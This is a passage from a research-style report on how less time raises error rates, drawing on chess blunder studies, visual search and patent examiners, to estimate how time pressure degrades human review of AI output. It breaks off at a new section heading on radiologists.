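|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 165 seconds | 51% | 14.5 |
| Rapid | 48 seconds | 49% | 18.6 |
| Slow blitz | 25 seconds | 47% | 22.2 |
| Fast blitz | 11 seconds | 45% | 24.3 |

With about a sixteenth of the time, players still found the engine's first choice nearly as often, but their average loss per move rose by 68%. If the engine's first choices are counted as zero loss, the average loss on other moves rose from about 30 centipawns to 44. Hurried experts therefore made somewhat more errors and noticeably larger ones, and counting only best moves would mostly hide this decline. The faster formats include only players whose matches were tied, so the figures don't compare identical groups, and the fastest format had only 109 games.

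Players under time pressure also chose less risky moves. Carow and Witzig measured the difficulty of a position with a neural network, which they trained on about two million games to predict how many centipawns a strong player would lose there. They treated a move as risky if the difficulty of the player's next position depended heavily on which of the opponent's five best replies came. Using the different starting times to estimate the effect of the clock, they found that each minute less lowered the risk measure by 0.12%. Going from 90 minutes to 5 would lower it by about 10% if the effect is constant. That is similar to the difference between openings that chess experts class as neutral for both players and those they class as solid for both.

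This shift is small, but it means the players partly controlled which positions they faced next. The average predicted difficulty of their positions stayed between about 18 and 19 centipawns in all four formats, so harder positions don't explain the rise in losses. Reviewers with less time usually can't make their items easier except by skipping the hard parts.

### Similar shapes, different levels

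In all of these studies, players made more or larger errors when they had less time. Where the data cover several amounts of time, each second generally matters more when little time is left, much as on the laboratory curve. In the World Cups, cutting the average time per move from 165 to 48 seconds added about 0.03 centipawns of loss for each second removed. Below 48 seconds, each second removed added about 0.15. Blunder rates also rose by fairly similar proportions across the studies.

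| Players | What counts as a blunder | More time | Less time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online amateurs in simple endings (Anderson and colleagues) | Giving away a win or draw | 5–7.5% | about 11% | 1.5–2.2 |
| Online players rated 2000–2099 (Jordi_Agost) | Loss of 100 centipawns | 12.0% | 22.7% | 1.9 |
| Online players rated 800–899 (Jordi_Agost) | Loss of 100 centipawns | 21.4% | 32.4% | 1.5 |
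| Grandmasters (Chabris and Hearst, as given by Gobet) | Loss of 150 centipawns | 0.50% | 0.69% | 1.4 |

The percentages can't be compared across studies. The online players' rates are far higher than the grandmasters' partly because the online players are weaker, but also because a 100-centipawn threshold includes many moves that a 150-centipawn threshold excludes. Studies with stricter thresholds don't always report lower rates. ChessBase's *Grandmaster blunders* used another engine and counted only losses of two pawns or more, yet found them on 1.07% of moves by players rated above 2500 in 2014. That is twice the rate Chabris and Hearst found in slow games with a looser threshold. The engine, the mix of players and the treatment of games that are already decided could all contribute to the difference. Jeremic and colleagues, for example, ignored errors that left the player at least three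 pawns ahead.

Using different engines for fast and slow games can distort a comparison. In the Monaco games, the rise in blunders would look like 44% instead of 36.5% if the newer engine's rate for fast games (7.21 per 1,000 moves) were compared with the older engine's rate for slow games (5.02). The table also measures "less time" in different ways. The online studies use the time left for the rest of the game, while the grandmaster figures use the average time per move. Ratios within one study are safer because the engine and threshold stay the same, but they still depend on the threshold chosen. In the World Cup games, the share of moves that missed the engine's first choice rose by only about an eighth from the slowest format to the fastest, while the average loss rose by two-thirds.

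## How much of the rise in chess errors does the clock cause?

Chess players make more errors as their time runs down, but they also make more errors on the moves they think about longest. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports both patterns in eleven world championship matches. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves, then another hour for the next 16. Players averaged over six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20 and under two minutes on moves 36 to 40. Their average loss per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40, then dropped sharply over the next five moves, once they had the extra hour.

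For most of the game, moves that took at least a minute were worse on average than quicker ones, but from moves 36 to 40 the quicker moves were worse. Quick moves were also worse when players had five minutes or less before the 40-move deadline than when they had longer. Players sometimes move quickly because they see the answer, and sometimes because they have no time to look for it.

Errors drop after move 40, when players gain an hour on the clock. The position changes little from one move to the next, so the drop suggests that the extra time helped. But a player who blunders on move 38 may resign before move 41, so the games that continue may be those in which players were already making fewer errors.

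### Why slow moves look worse

A selection effect is a misleading link between time and error that arises because people spend more time on hard cases or face them when time is short. In the invented example below, a player faces 1,000 easy positions and 1,000 hard ones, and thinks longer about most of the hard ones.

| Position | Quick moves | Errors | Slow moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
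| Easy | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 3 (3%) |
| Hard | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 200 (25%) |
| All | 1,100 | 125 (11%) | 900 | 203 (23%) |

Thinking longer lowers the error rate in both kinds of position. Slow moves still go wrong twice as often as quick ones overall, because most of them come from hard positions. A coach who looked only at the bottom row might tell the player to move quickly every time. If the error rates for quick moves stayed the same, following that advice would raise the player's total errors from 328 to 450.

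Comparing moves made with plenty of time left to moves made with little has a similar problem. Players often run short of time because the game has been difficult, and it may still be difficult when they do. If so, some of their errors would have happened even with more time, and the raw rise in errors would overstate the clock's effect. The raw rise can also understate the effect, because positions late in the game may be simpler and Carow and Witzig found that hurried players choose slightly less risky moves.

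### Grandmasters' thinking time

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, tried to remove these differences statistically. They analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2500, who each had at least two hours. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which players often know by heart. They judged a move by whether it matched the choice of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and 56.5% of moves did. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, and controlled for the move number and which side stood better.

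Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. When Sunde and colleagues also controlled for the remaining clock time, the number of positions the engine had to search, and the gap in value between the best and second-best moves, the drop was still 1.6 points per minute. Either longer thought makes moves worse, or these measures miss much of what makes a position hard for a person. The second explanation is more plausible, because an engine's workload is a poor guide to what people find confusing.

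Before adjustment for other factors, each extra minute left on the clock was associated with a 0.19-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. Players with more time left also spent longer on each move, about six seconds for each extra minute, and longer thinking was associated with worse moves. When the analysis held time spent and difficulty fixed, each extra minute left on the clock was associated with a 0.06-percentage-point higher chance of playing the best move. At that rate, an extra half hour would add about two percentage points.

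Even this small benefit is hard to interpret. A short clock probably does most of its harm by making players think less, and holding time spent fixed removes that effect. The remaining difference might come from stress or from another selection effect, since a player who spends three minutes on a move with five minutes left probably finds the position harder than one who spends three minutes with an hour left. The 0.06-point figure is therefore not an estimate of the clock's total effect.

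*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) extended the analysis to more than 215,000 moves and added faster games.

| Format | Chance of best move, per extra minute spent | Chance of best move, per extra minute left, with time spent and difficulty fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | −2.3 points | +0.08 points |
| Rapid | −13.4 points | +0.6 points |
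| Blitz | −66.6 points | +2.2 points |

The blitz figure looks large because it is given per minute, and a blitz game may allow only three minutes. A difference of ten seconds corresponds to about 11 points. When Sunde and colleagues sorted the moves in each format by speed, the chance of playing the best move fell by similar amounts from the fastest tenth to the slowest in all three formats. They also tried a more human measure of difficulty from Maia, a neural network that predicts people's moves without calculating ahead. Players did better where Maia's preferred move was closer to the engine's, but longer thinking was still associated with worse moves.

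People can easily misread this result in either direction. The 2022 study reports only an association between longer thinking and worse decisions at a given objective difficulty, and notes that nobody assigned thinking times at random. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Complex decisions*, quotes Sunde as concluding that, at a given objective difficulty, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions", which sounds like advice to think less. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), a paper about another network that predicts human moves, cites the study as showing that faster decisions are worse, which is the opposite of what it found.

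### Not knowing how close the options are

The drift-diffusion model already predicts that wrong answers take longer than right ones when easy and hard items are mixed. Sunde and colleagues explain their results with a version in which players don't know at first which move is better or by how much, and learn about both as they think.

In this version, thinking longer gives players more information, which raises their chance of finding the best move. But players stop early when the evidence is strong or when they happen to grasp the position quickly, so they think longest about positions where the evidence was weak or understanding came slowly. If players' initial expectations are right on average, these two selection effects outweigh the benefit of the extra information, and slow moves turn out worse even though thinking helps.

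The grandmasters' moves fit this account, but they don't rule out others. For example, some players may think longer and reject a good first idea, and the data can't show how often that happens.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020), dealt with difficulty differently. The researchers gave 106,391 positions from grandmaster games to an engine weakened to about the grandmasters' strength, then used a full-strength engine to score both the human's move and the weakened engine's. A position that is hard for both should lower both scores, so comparing them removes some of the effect of difficulty.

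With an extra hour on the clock, players were 3.9 percentage points more likely to do better than the weakened engine and 2.5 points less likely to do worse. This held even without holding time spent fixed, probably because the comparison with the engine had removed some of the differences in difficulty between positions. But with the remaining clock held fixed, each extra minute spent on a move raised the chance of doing worse by 1.5 points and the chance of doing better by only 0.7 points. The positions that are hard for a grandmaster aren't always hard for a weakened engine, so the comparison can remove only part of the selection effect.

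### The same board with a different clock

A more direct approach is to keep the board the same and change only the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) did this with a neural network in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained the network to predict human moves from 1.8 billion positions in Lichess games, mostly by players rated 1200 to 2500. The network received the board, both players' ratings, the time control, both remaining clocks and the time taken over the last eight moves. They trained a second network the same way but blanked out the time information. They tested both networks on games from May 2026, all played after the games in the training data.

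Humans lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half of their starting time left, which Dziwniel and Lu call a comfortable clock. They lost 136 on a critical clock, with less than 5% left, or under nine seconds in a three-minute game. Players spent an average of 4.5 seconds per move on a comfortable clock and 1.2 seconds on a critical one.

The network that was given the clock time reproduced this decline closely. On critical clocks, its average loss was 1.4 centipawns higher than the humans', a difference that could be due to chance. The network without the clock time played better than the humans in those positions, with an average loss 14.9 centipawns lower than theirs.

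Dziwniel and Lu then took 183,426 positions in which humans really had been short of time. They kept each board as it was but told the network that the player had a comfortable clock and had been moving at a comfortable pace. These are the blunder rates on the boards where the real clock was critical:

| Who chose the move | Clock | Blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Real | 11.6% |
| Network that sees the clock | Real | 11.4% |
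| Network that sees the clock | Comfortable | 9.0% |
| Network that doesn't see the clock | None | 9.5% |

With the comfortable clock, the network made about a fifth fewer blunders. In a separate test on a broader sample of boards, Dziwniel and Lu reduced the time on the clock step by step from 100% to 2% of the starting time, and the network's blunder rate rose from 5.2% to 8.8%.

Both effects are much smaller than the raw rise in losses. Average loss more than doubled between comfortable and critical clocks, while the network's blunder rate rose by 27% on the time-trouble boards and by 69% on the broader sample. Part of the gap comes from differences between the boards. Even with a comfortable clock, the network blundered on 9.0% of the time-trouble boards, compared with 5.2% of the broader sample with a full clock, so players in time trouble seem to face positions where they would make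 more errors anyway.

Unlike the blunder rate, average loss reflects the size of errors as well as their frequency, and Carow and Witzig found larger errors in the faster games of World Cup tiebreaks. The smaller percentage rise on the time-trouble boards is consistent with Anderson and colleagues' finding that extra time helps proportionally less in dangerous positions.

The clock seems to cause roughly 40% to 60% of the rise in blunders, with differences between the boards causing the rest. The network blundered on 5.2% of moves on the broader sample with a full clock and on 11.4% on the time-trouble boards with the real clock, a gap of 6.2 points. The clock accounts for 2.4 of those points when measured on the time-trouble boards and 3.6 when measured on the broader sample. The split is approximate because the broader sample probably includes some time-trouble boards, and a comfortable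 clock isn't the same as a full one.

### Why a network can't replace a trial

In a randomised trial, researchers would give many players the same positions and randomly assign how much time each one had. Players with short and long clocks would then be alike on average in every other way. But the network learned from games in which players ran down their own clocks. Suppose two players with the same rating reach the same board, and one has only ten seconds left because the whole game has been confusing. The network's inputs include the low clock but not the confusion, so its estimate of the clock's effect may include errors that the confusion caused, and would then be too large.

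The close match between 11.4% and 11.6% shows that the network predicts well when players are short of time, but the 9.0% is unconfirmed because no humans played those boards with comfortable clocks. Comfortable clocks are probably also rare on boards of this kind, so the network probably had few examples to learn from.

Two other concerns are less serious. One is that the network's predictions might depend on clues on the board rather than the clock. Dziwniel and Lu tested this with a larger version, which predicted moves in critical time trouble 4.9 points more accurately than Maia-3, a leading network that doesn't use the clock. When they randomly swapped the clocks and recent move times between positions, that lead shrank by 4.3 points. The other concern comes from Kumar S, who reports that networks trained on human games underpredict blunders because they favour the most common move.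 Dziwniel and Lu largely avoided this by drawing moves at random according to the network's predicted probabilities, which let the network match the human blunder rate.

The blunder figures come from one training run per network. Dziwniel and Lu acknowledge that their results "describe models fitted to that data rather than human behavior itself", but they label one chart "blunders are clock-caused", which this design cannot show.

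### Giving the same people more or less time

Tournament organisers sometimes set the clock in a way that is closer to a trial. In 1998 and 1999, the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee hosted a blitz tournament alongside its normal one, and 20 grandmasters played in both. Vidulich and Tsang compared 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. They counted a move as a blunder if the engine found a better one, however small the difference.

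| | Normal games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves that were blunders | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of a blunder | 98 centipawns | 145 centipawns |
| Average loss per move | 20 centipawns | 38 centipawns |

The average loss nearly doubled, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. The organisers chose the time limits, so the result can't come from slow or confused players running their own clocks down. The positions differed between the two games, and an early mistake in blitz could have led to harder positions later. But that is also a consequence of having less time, so it belongs in an estimate of the clock's total effect. Among grandmasters, a very large cut in time therefore seems to raise the average loss substantially, with larger errors contributing at least as much as more frequent ones.

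Laboratory experiments can hold the position fixed as well as the player. Vidulich and Tsang describe one by Moxley and colleagues (2012), in which players had five minutes for each position and said their thoughts aloud. Software compared the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose. The final moves were better, especially in difficult positions, and both stronger and weaker players benefited from the extra time. The players often changed their minds:

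| Average rating | Kept first move in easy positions | Kept first move in difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2194 | 73% | 22% |
| 1836 | 50% | 25% |

Each comparison involves the same person and the same board, so differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement. But the first move a player mentions may not be the one they would choose under a deadline. Someone with ten seconds might compare two or three moves before deciding, and if so, the experiment overstates the benefit of more time. Players may also have thought silently before they first spoke, which would make the benefit look too small.

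Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, asked players for a fast choice, then for other candidate moves, and finally for the best move. Some positions called for long-term planning and others for short-term tactics. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. But in a later replication with lower-rated players, quick choices were no worse than considered ones. Extra thinking time therefore doesn't help in every position or at every level of skill. Some players may have stuck with their quick answer when asked again, which would hide part of the benefit of extra time.

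### Can a time warning cause errors?

Lichess sounds an alarm and turns the clock red when a player's time runs low. *I analysed 68 million lichess games*, a post on the site's forum, reports a sudden jump in blunders at about that moment. The jump came with 40 seconds left in five-minute games, 60 seconds left in ten-minute games and 20 seconds left in a third format. The post's author believes the alarm sounds at exactly these times. Blunders then fell briefly before rising again as the clock approached zero.

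A gradual loss of thinking time wouldn't produce a jump followed by a dip, or make the jump move with the alarm. The author's theory is that the alarm startles players into one bad move, after which they recover. Other forum users suggested that players notice they are short of time and speed up, or that they simplify the position afterwards. There could also be a selection effect, because players deep in thought over a difficult position may move when the alarm sounds, which would make difficult positions unusually common among the moves made at that moment.

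The author conceded that the analysis does not prove that the alarm causes errors. If it does, a countdown on a reviewer's screen might also cause errors, in addition to any caused by the time limit itself. Lichess could test the alarm's effect by switching it off for a random half of its players and comparing their blunders with those of the other half.

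## Is checking someone else's answer like choosing a chess move?

Even a perfect experiment on time limits in chess would measure how well people choose moves, not how well they review AI outputs. The two tasks differ in several ways, and most of the differences suggest that chess understates how much time pressure worsens review.

### One good move or every possible flaw

In the positions that Anderson and colleagues analysed, the player always had at least one sound move, and often only one legal move was a blunder. A player can stop looking after finding a sound move, without working out what is wrong with the others, but a reviewer has to keep checking after finding a correct sentence, because the error may be in any of the rest.

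Suppose a report makes 20 factual claims, one of them is false, and each takes 30 seconds to look up, so a full check takes ten minutes. A reviewer who picks claims at random has a 50% chance of checking the false one in five minutes and a 10% chance in one minute. Each minute removed lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, whereas in chess and in the laboratory the first cuts to a generous time limit do little harm. Chess would therefore understate the harm of a moderate cut in review time.

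Reviewers who know where AI systems tend to go wrong can check the doubtful claims first, so their first few minutes are more useful than their last few. Reports with several errors are also easier to reject. If three of the 20 claims are wrong, the reviewer with five minutes has an 89% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who stops after correcting one error may still miss the other two.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Chess has no equivalent, because a player's options are all on the board and a computer can list them. A summary of a drug trial can leave out a serious side effect even if every sentence in it is true. Only someone who knows the trial or reads the original can tell that something is missing, so the omission is almost impossible to catch when the reviewer only has time to read the summary.

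### When errors are rare

Chess players often face positions where they could blunder. Anderson and colleagues left out positions where no legal move was a blunder, so a mistake was possible in every decision they counted. A reviewer of good AI output, by contrast, may see fifty correct items for each wrong one.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how the rarity of targets affects visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If reviewers behaved the same way with 1,000 AI outputs, ten of them wrong, they would miss about three errors, compared with about one at the 7% miss rate.

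Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or below. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and American airport screeners among those who show the effect, so training doesn't remove it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%.

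Accepting more readily when errors are rare can be reasonable, and hurry can make it more so. If a reviewer is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong items, a rejection is more likely to be correct than mistaken only when the share of wrong items exceeds the reviewer's own error rate. In the drift-diffusion model, with strong evidence, that error rate was 12% with the boundary at 1 and 27% with the boundary at 0.5. Here is what those rates would produce in a queue of 100 items, 10 of them wrong:

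| | Errors caught | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Boundary at 0.5 (hurried) | 7 | 24 |

About three-quarters of the hurried reviewer's rejections are mistaken. A reviewer who learns this has good reason to reject less often, unless a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, but then more errors get through. The rarity of errors and time pressure therefore probably worsen each other's effects, and we would underestimate the combined effect if we relied on evidence from chess.

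However, more time may not solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, and forcing them to respond more slowly didn't work. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but it also increased false alarms.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, at least in dynamic displays, people miss rare targets because an item must look more like a target before they respond to it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and mainly blame drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If either of the last two explanations is right, reviewers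 will miss rare errors even when they have plenty of time. Estimates based on chess would then be too low for how many errors reviewers miss and too high for how many more they would catch with extra time.

### Starting from a finished answer

Judging a proposed move can be easier than finding one. In *Deception Chess*, an experiment by users of the forum LessWrong, a weak player (rated roughly 800 to 900) played a computer with help from three stronger advisers (about 1500 to 1600), two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The game took about two and a half hours, or four minutes per move, and the player won. The player said that comparing the suggested moves was much easier than finding the best move alone.

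But the player didn't work out whom to trust, and put a 70% chance on one of the dishonest advisers being the honest one. That adviser had given mostly good advice to build trust, and had once accidentally saved the player from a serious mistake. In the second game, a newcomer to chess lost to a computer. With time running out, the newcomer made the decisive blunder even though the honest adviser insisted the move was terrible. The organiser mainly blamed the lack of time, though the newcomer had also struggled with chess notation. There were only two games, with different players and opponents, so they can't show how much time pressure mattered.

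*When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 102 tournament players in Lebanon. Each player judged 20 positions in two rounds of ten, choosing from four scores that gave White or Black a slight or a large advantage. They had eight minutes per round, then saw an adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. One adviser had a rating of 2335, higher than any player's, and got 75% of the positions right. The other was an unrated casual player who got 15% right, which is worse than guessing. Some players knew which adviser they had, while others knew only that it could be either.

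This is how often players kept their own answer when the adviser disagreed with it:

| What players knew about the adviser | Lower-rated players | Higher-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 2335 | 47% | 53% |
| Unrated | 79% | 84% |
| Could be either | 64% | 80% |

Players who knew how strong the adviser was made some use of that information. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know the adviser's strength. The expert's answers raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 51% among higher-rated players and from 33% to 43% among lower-rated ones. Players would have got 75% right by copying every answer from the expert.

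These players relied too much on their own judgment, whereas people usually worry that reviewers will rely too much on the AI. One likely reason is that they had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer normally sees the AI's answer first and may never form one of their own. Everyone also had the same time limits, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure makes people worse at judging advice.

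In *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles with advice from an AI. For each puzzle, they picked a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice and learned how good that choice was. The AI was right 80% of the time in one part of the experiment and 20% in the other. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the team's work as a sign that people's reliance on AI may depend more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI.

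Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, ran an online experiment with a decision-support AI and found that people who knew more about the domain trusted it less. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate*, found that people accepted an AI teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI than when they believed it was a person.

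If people resist bad advice because they are confident in their own answer, a reviewer with no time to form one should accept more bad advice. A plausible answer can also stop people from looking for a better one, much as a familiar move does in chess. Evidence from speed chess would then understate the harm that time pressure does to review, but it would overstate the harm where an answer is hard to produce and quick to verify, as with a crossword solution. These experiments are about trust, though, so the effect of time pressure on trust needs a separate test.

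The advice in these studies was also wrong at least a fifth of the time, far more often than a reviewer of good AI output would see. In Emmen (2015), a master's thesis that used chess puzzles, the computer assistants never offered the best solution.

Even good advice can lead to worse decisions later. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes an experiment in which about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, received accurate signals from an AI. Players who followed a recommended move played worse afterwards, perhaps because they hadn't worked out the plan behind it. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a paragraph without understanding it may judge the next one less well.

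### Chess has no false alarms

Blunder rates in chess don't measure anything like a reviewer's false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items the reviewer rejects. Rejecting a correct item wastes someone's time and may introduce an error when the reviewer "fixes" it. A chess player who rejects a sound move loses nothing by playing another sound move instead, and the game record doesn't show the rejection.

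Suppose time pressure lowers a reviewer's d′ from 1.8 to 1.2. If the reviewer keeps the false alarm rate at 10%, the detection rate falls from 70% to 47%. If the reviewer flags more answers to keep the detection rate at 70%, the false alarm rate rises to 25%. Evidence from chess could therefore overstate or understate the loss of detection, depending on how the reviewer responds, and it doesn't measure how many more correct answers would be wrongly flagged.

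### Reading time and practice

Unlike a chess player looking at a board, a reviewer has to read line by line. At 240 words a minute, reading a 1,200-word report once takes five minutes, before any checking. In three-minute chess games, blunder rates stayed nearly flat until players had about ten seconds left, but a reviewer would read only 40 words of the report in that time. Applying the chess timings directly to review would therefore greatly understate the harm from time pressure.

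Comparing proportions instead of seconds doesn't fully solve this. The grandmasters in Monaco had less than a sixth of their usual time per move, but could still look at every piece. A sixth of a ten-minute review is 100 seconds, enough to read a third of the report. Skimming would cover more but probably miss the subtle errors.

Chess players have also practised with unusually exact feedback. They soon find out when a move loses a piece, and an engine can show them the mistakes their opponents missed. *Training with AI*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, covers more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, and finds that access to chess computers in the 1970s and 1980s measurably affected players' performance. Reviewers learn about some of their false alarms because authors complain, but they may never find out about an error they missed, so they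 can review for years without learning which kinds of error they miss.

Reviewers who get poor feedback on their work probably recognise fewer errors at a glance and rely more on slow checks, so time pressure should hurt them more than it hurts chess players. However, when time ran short, weaker chess players' blunder rates rose by a smaller proportion than stronger players' did. Similarly, less practised reviewers may miss more errors than practised ones however much time they have, but lose no larger a share of their detection rate when rushed.

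### An engine score doesn't measure difficulty

Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, collected 1,661 common Lichess opening positions that the engine Stockfish scores within 10 centipawns of level. Players reached these positions about 16 million times in October 2025. If a level score meant that both sides were equally hard to play, results should have matched what the players' ratings predicted, whichever side they had.

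In many positions one side did slightly better than the ratings predicted, typically by about two percentage points of White's score. In 71 positions the gap was at least five percentage points, roughly the effect of a 50-point difference in rating. Some of these positions were full of tactical threats, but others were quiet.

Park tested whether the gaps were just chance by randomly dividing the accounts into two groups and keeping only games between members of the same group. Among positions from the same opening, a gap one point larger in one group went with a gap about 0.69 points larger in the other. Without measurement noise, the figure would have been close to one. The gaps also reappeared in games from June 2026, including games between accounts that weren't in the October data.

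Players on the worse side also thought longer, taking about 4.2 seconds over their move in the 71 positions, compared with 2.5 for players on the better side. But Park doesn't claim that the positions cause the gaps. People choose their openings, so players on the better side may have prepared their replies in advance. The analysis covers results and thinking times but doesn't grade the moves, so it can't show that the worse side made more errors.

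An answer key for AI output, like a chess engine's score, doesn't show how hard an error is for a person to spot. It can show that a summary contains a misspelt name and a wrong date, but not that reviewers will catch the name far more often. A detection rate measured on one set of known errors can therefore be too high or too low for another set, even if both sets contain the same number of equally serious errors.

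### What might carry over

Anderson and colleagues chose chess as a model system, a simple case that researchers study to learn about harder ones, as biologists study fruit flies. They expect skill, available time and difficulty to matter wherever people make errors. They also started with measures of difficulty that apply to other tasks, such as the number of options and how many are wrong. Blunder potential combines those two numbers. On this view, the percentages are specific to chess, but the shape of the curve and the three factors' order of importance may apply more widely.

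The curve's shape is better supported, because it appears in both laboratory tasks and chess. A reviewer checking a single claim probably follows a similar curve after finding the source. The curve should be more gradual for a whole report, because each extra minute lets the reviewer get to more claims.

The order of importance is less certain. In the tablebase study, the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock, which suggests that how hard an error is to spot may matter more than the reviewer's skill or time. But how well a factor predicts errors depends on how much it varies. If some reviewers have ten minutes per item and others have 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors had on average, time could easily matter most, because a reviewer without time to open a document will miss even obvious errors in it. Difficulty is more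 likely to matter most when all reviewers have time to read the whole item.

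## What happens when professional reviewers get less time?

Patent examiners, radiologists and programmers look for flaws in finished items, so their work is closer to checking AI output than chess is. But outside the laboratory, reviewers mostly set their own pace, and they may slow down for hard items. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where something unrelated to the item changed how much time the reviewer had.

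### Patent examiners after a promotion

An examiner at the US Patent Office reads a patent application, searches earlier patents and publications (known as prior art), and then either grants the patent or explains in writing why not. This takes 19 hours on average. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it has to grant the patent.

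The office also sets how many hours an examiner gets per application, and each promotion cuts that allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. For applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2 hours. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and used these cuts to measure what happens when the same examiner has less time.

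The setting is close to an experiment, although promotions weren't random. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group of examiners who work on the same technology, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better or worse applications. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using two features of applications that examiners can't influence. The share that inventors had already filed in Europe and Japan didn't change noticeably with promotion, and the share from large organisations hardly changed. The researchers also compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners don't affect the results.

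These are the changes between GS-7 and GS-14, as the time allowance fell by about half:

| Measure | Change | Change after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of the grounds for rejection | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Granted patents that Europe and Japan both allowed | – | −7.0 points |

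In an obviousness rejection, the examiner argues that the invention is only a trivial step beyond what people already knew. These rejections take especially long to write because the examiner often has to piece the argument together from several earlier documents. They also fell more than any other kind after promotions, which suggests that hurried examiners cut back most on the check that takes the most steps.

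More experience doesn't explain the rise in grants. The grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell gradually while the examiner stayed at the same grade. Examiners with more than eight years at GS-14 had a grant rate over five percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern either, since examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing any time.

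Looser supervision is a more serious alternative explanation. The last two promotions let examiners sign off some or all of their own decisions, so they may have granted more patents because nobody was checking. The grant rate also rose at earlier promotions, which don't formally change oversight, but supervisors might still have checked less closely. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, because supervisors would have had to relax suddenly at each promotion and then gradually tighten up again. Frakes and Wasserman also argue that examiners who were slacking off would have no particular reason to drop obviousness rejections, but this argument is weak because those rejections take the most work, which gives an examiner who wants to save effort good reason to drop them.

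### Were the examiners lenient, inaccurate or both?

The examiners clearly accepted more applications. It is harder to establish whether they also became worse at telling good applications from bad, because there is no definitive record of which inventions deserved a patent. Frakes and Wasserman used the decisions of the European and Japanese patent offices as a rough substitute, since both apply similar standards and spend more on each application. About 44% of the US-patented inventions submitted to both foreign offices were approved by both. The rate was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

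Leniency alone would produce some drop, because a more lenient examiner also grants weaker applications, but the size of the drop suggests that leniency may not be the whole explanation. Suppose examiners grant 60% of applications at GS-7 and 70% at GS-14, roughly in line with the smaller estimate. If leniency is the only change, one in seven of the patents granted at GS-14 is an extra one. To lower the average by seven points, these extra patents would have to succeed abroad about 49 points less often than the others. Only about half of the others succeed, so almost all of the extra ones would have to fail.

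It seems more likely that examiners also lost some ability to tell good applications from bad, which fits with their searching less. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The true drop could plausibly be between about 3 and 11 points, and leniency alone could easily explain a 3-point drop. Inventions that people try to patent on three continents may also differ from the rest.

Using the larger estimate, Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as one at GS-7.

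### Radiologists at double speed

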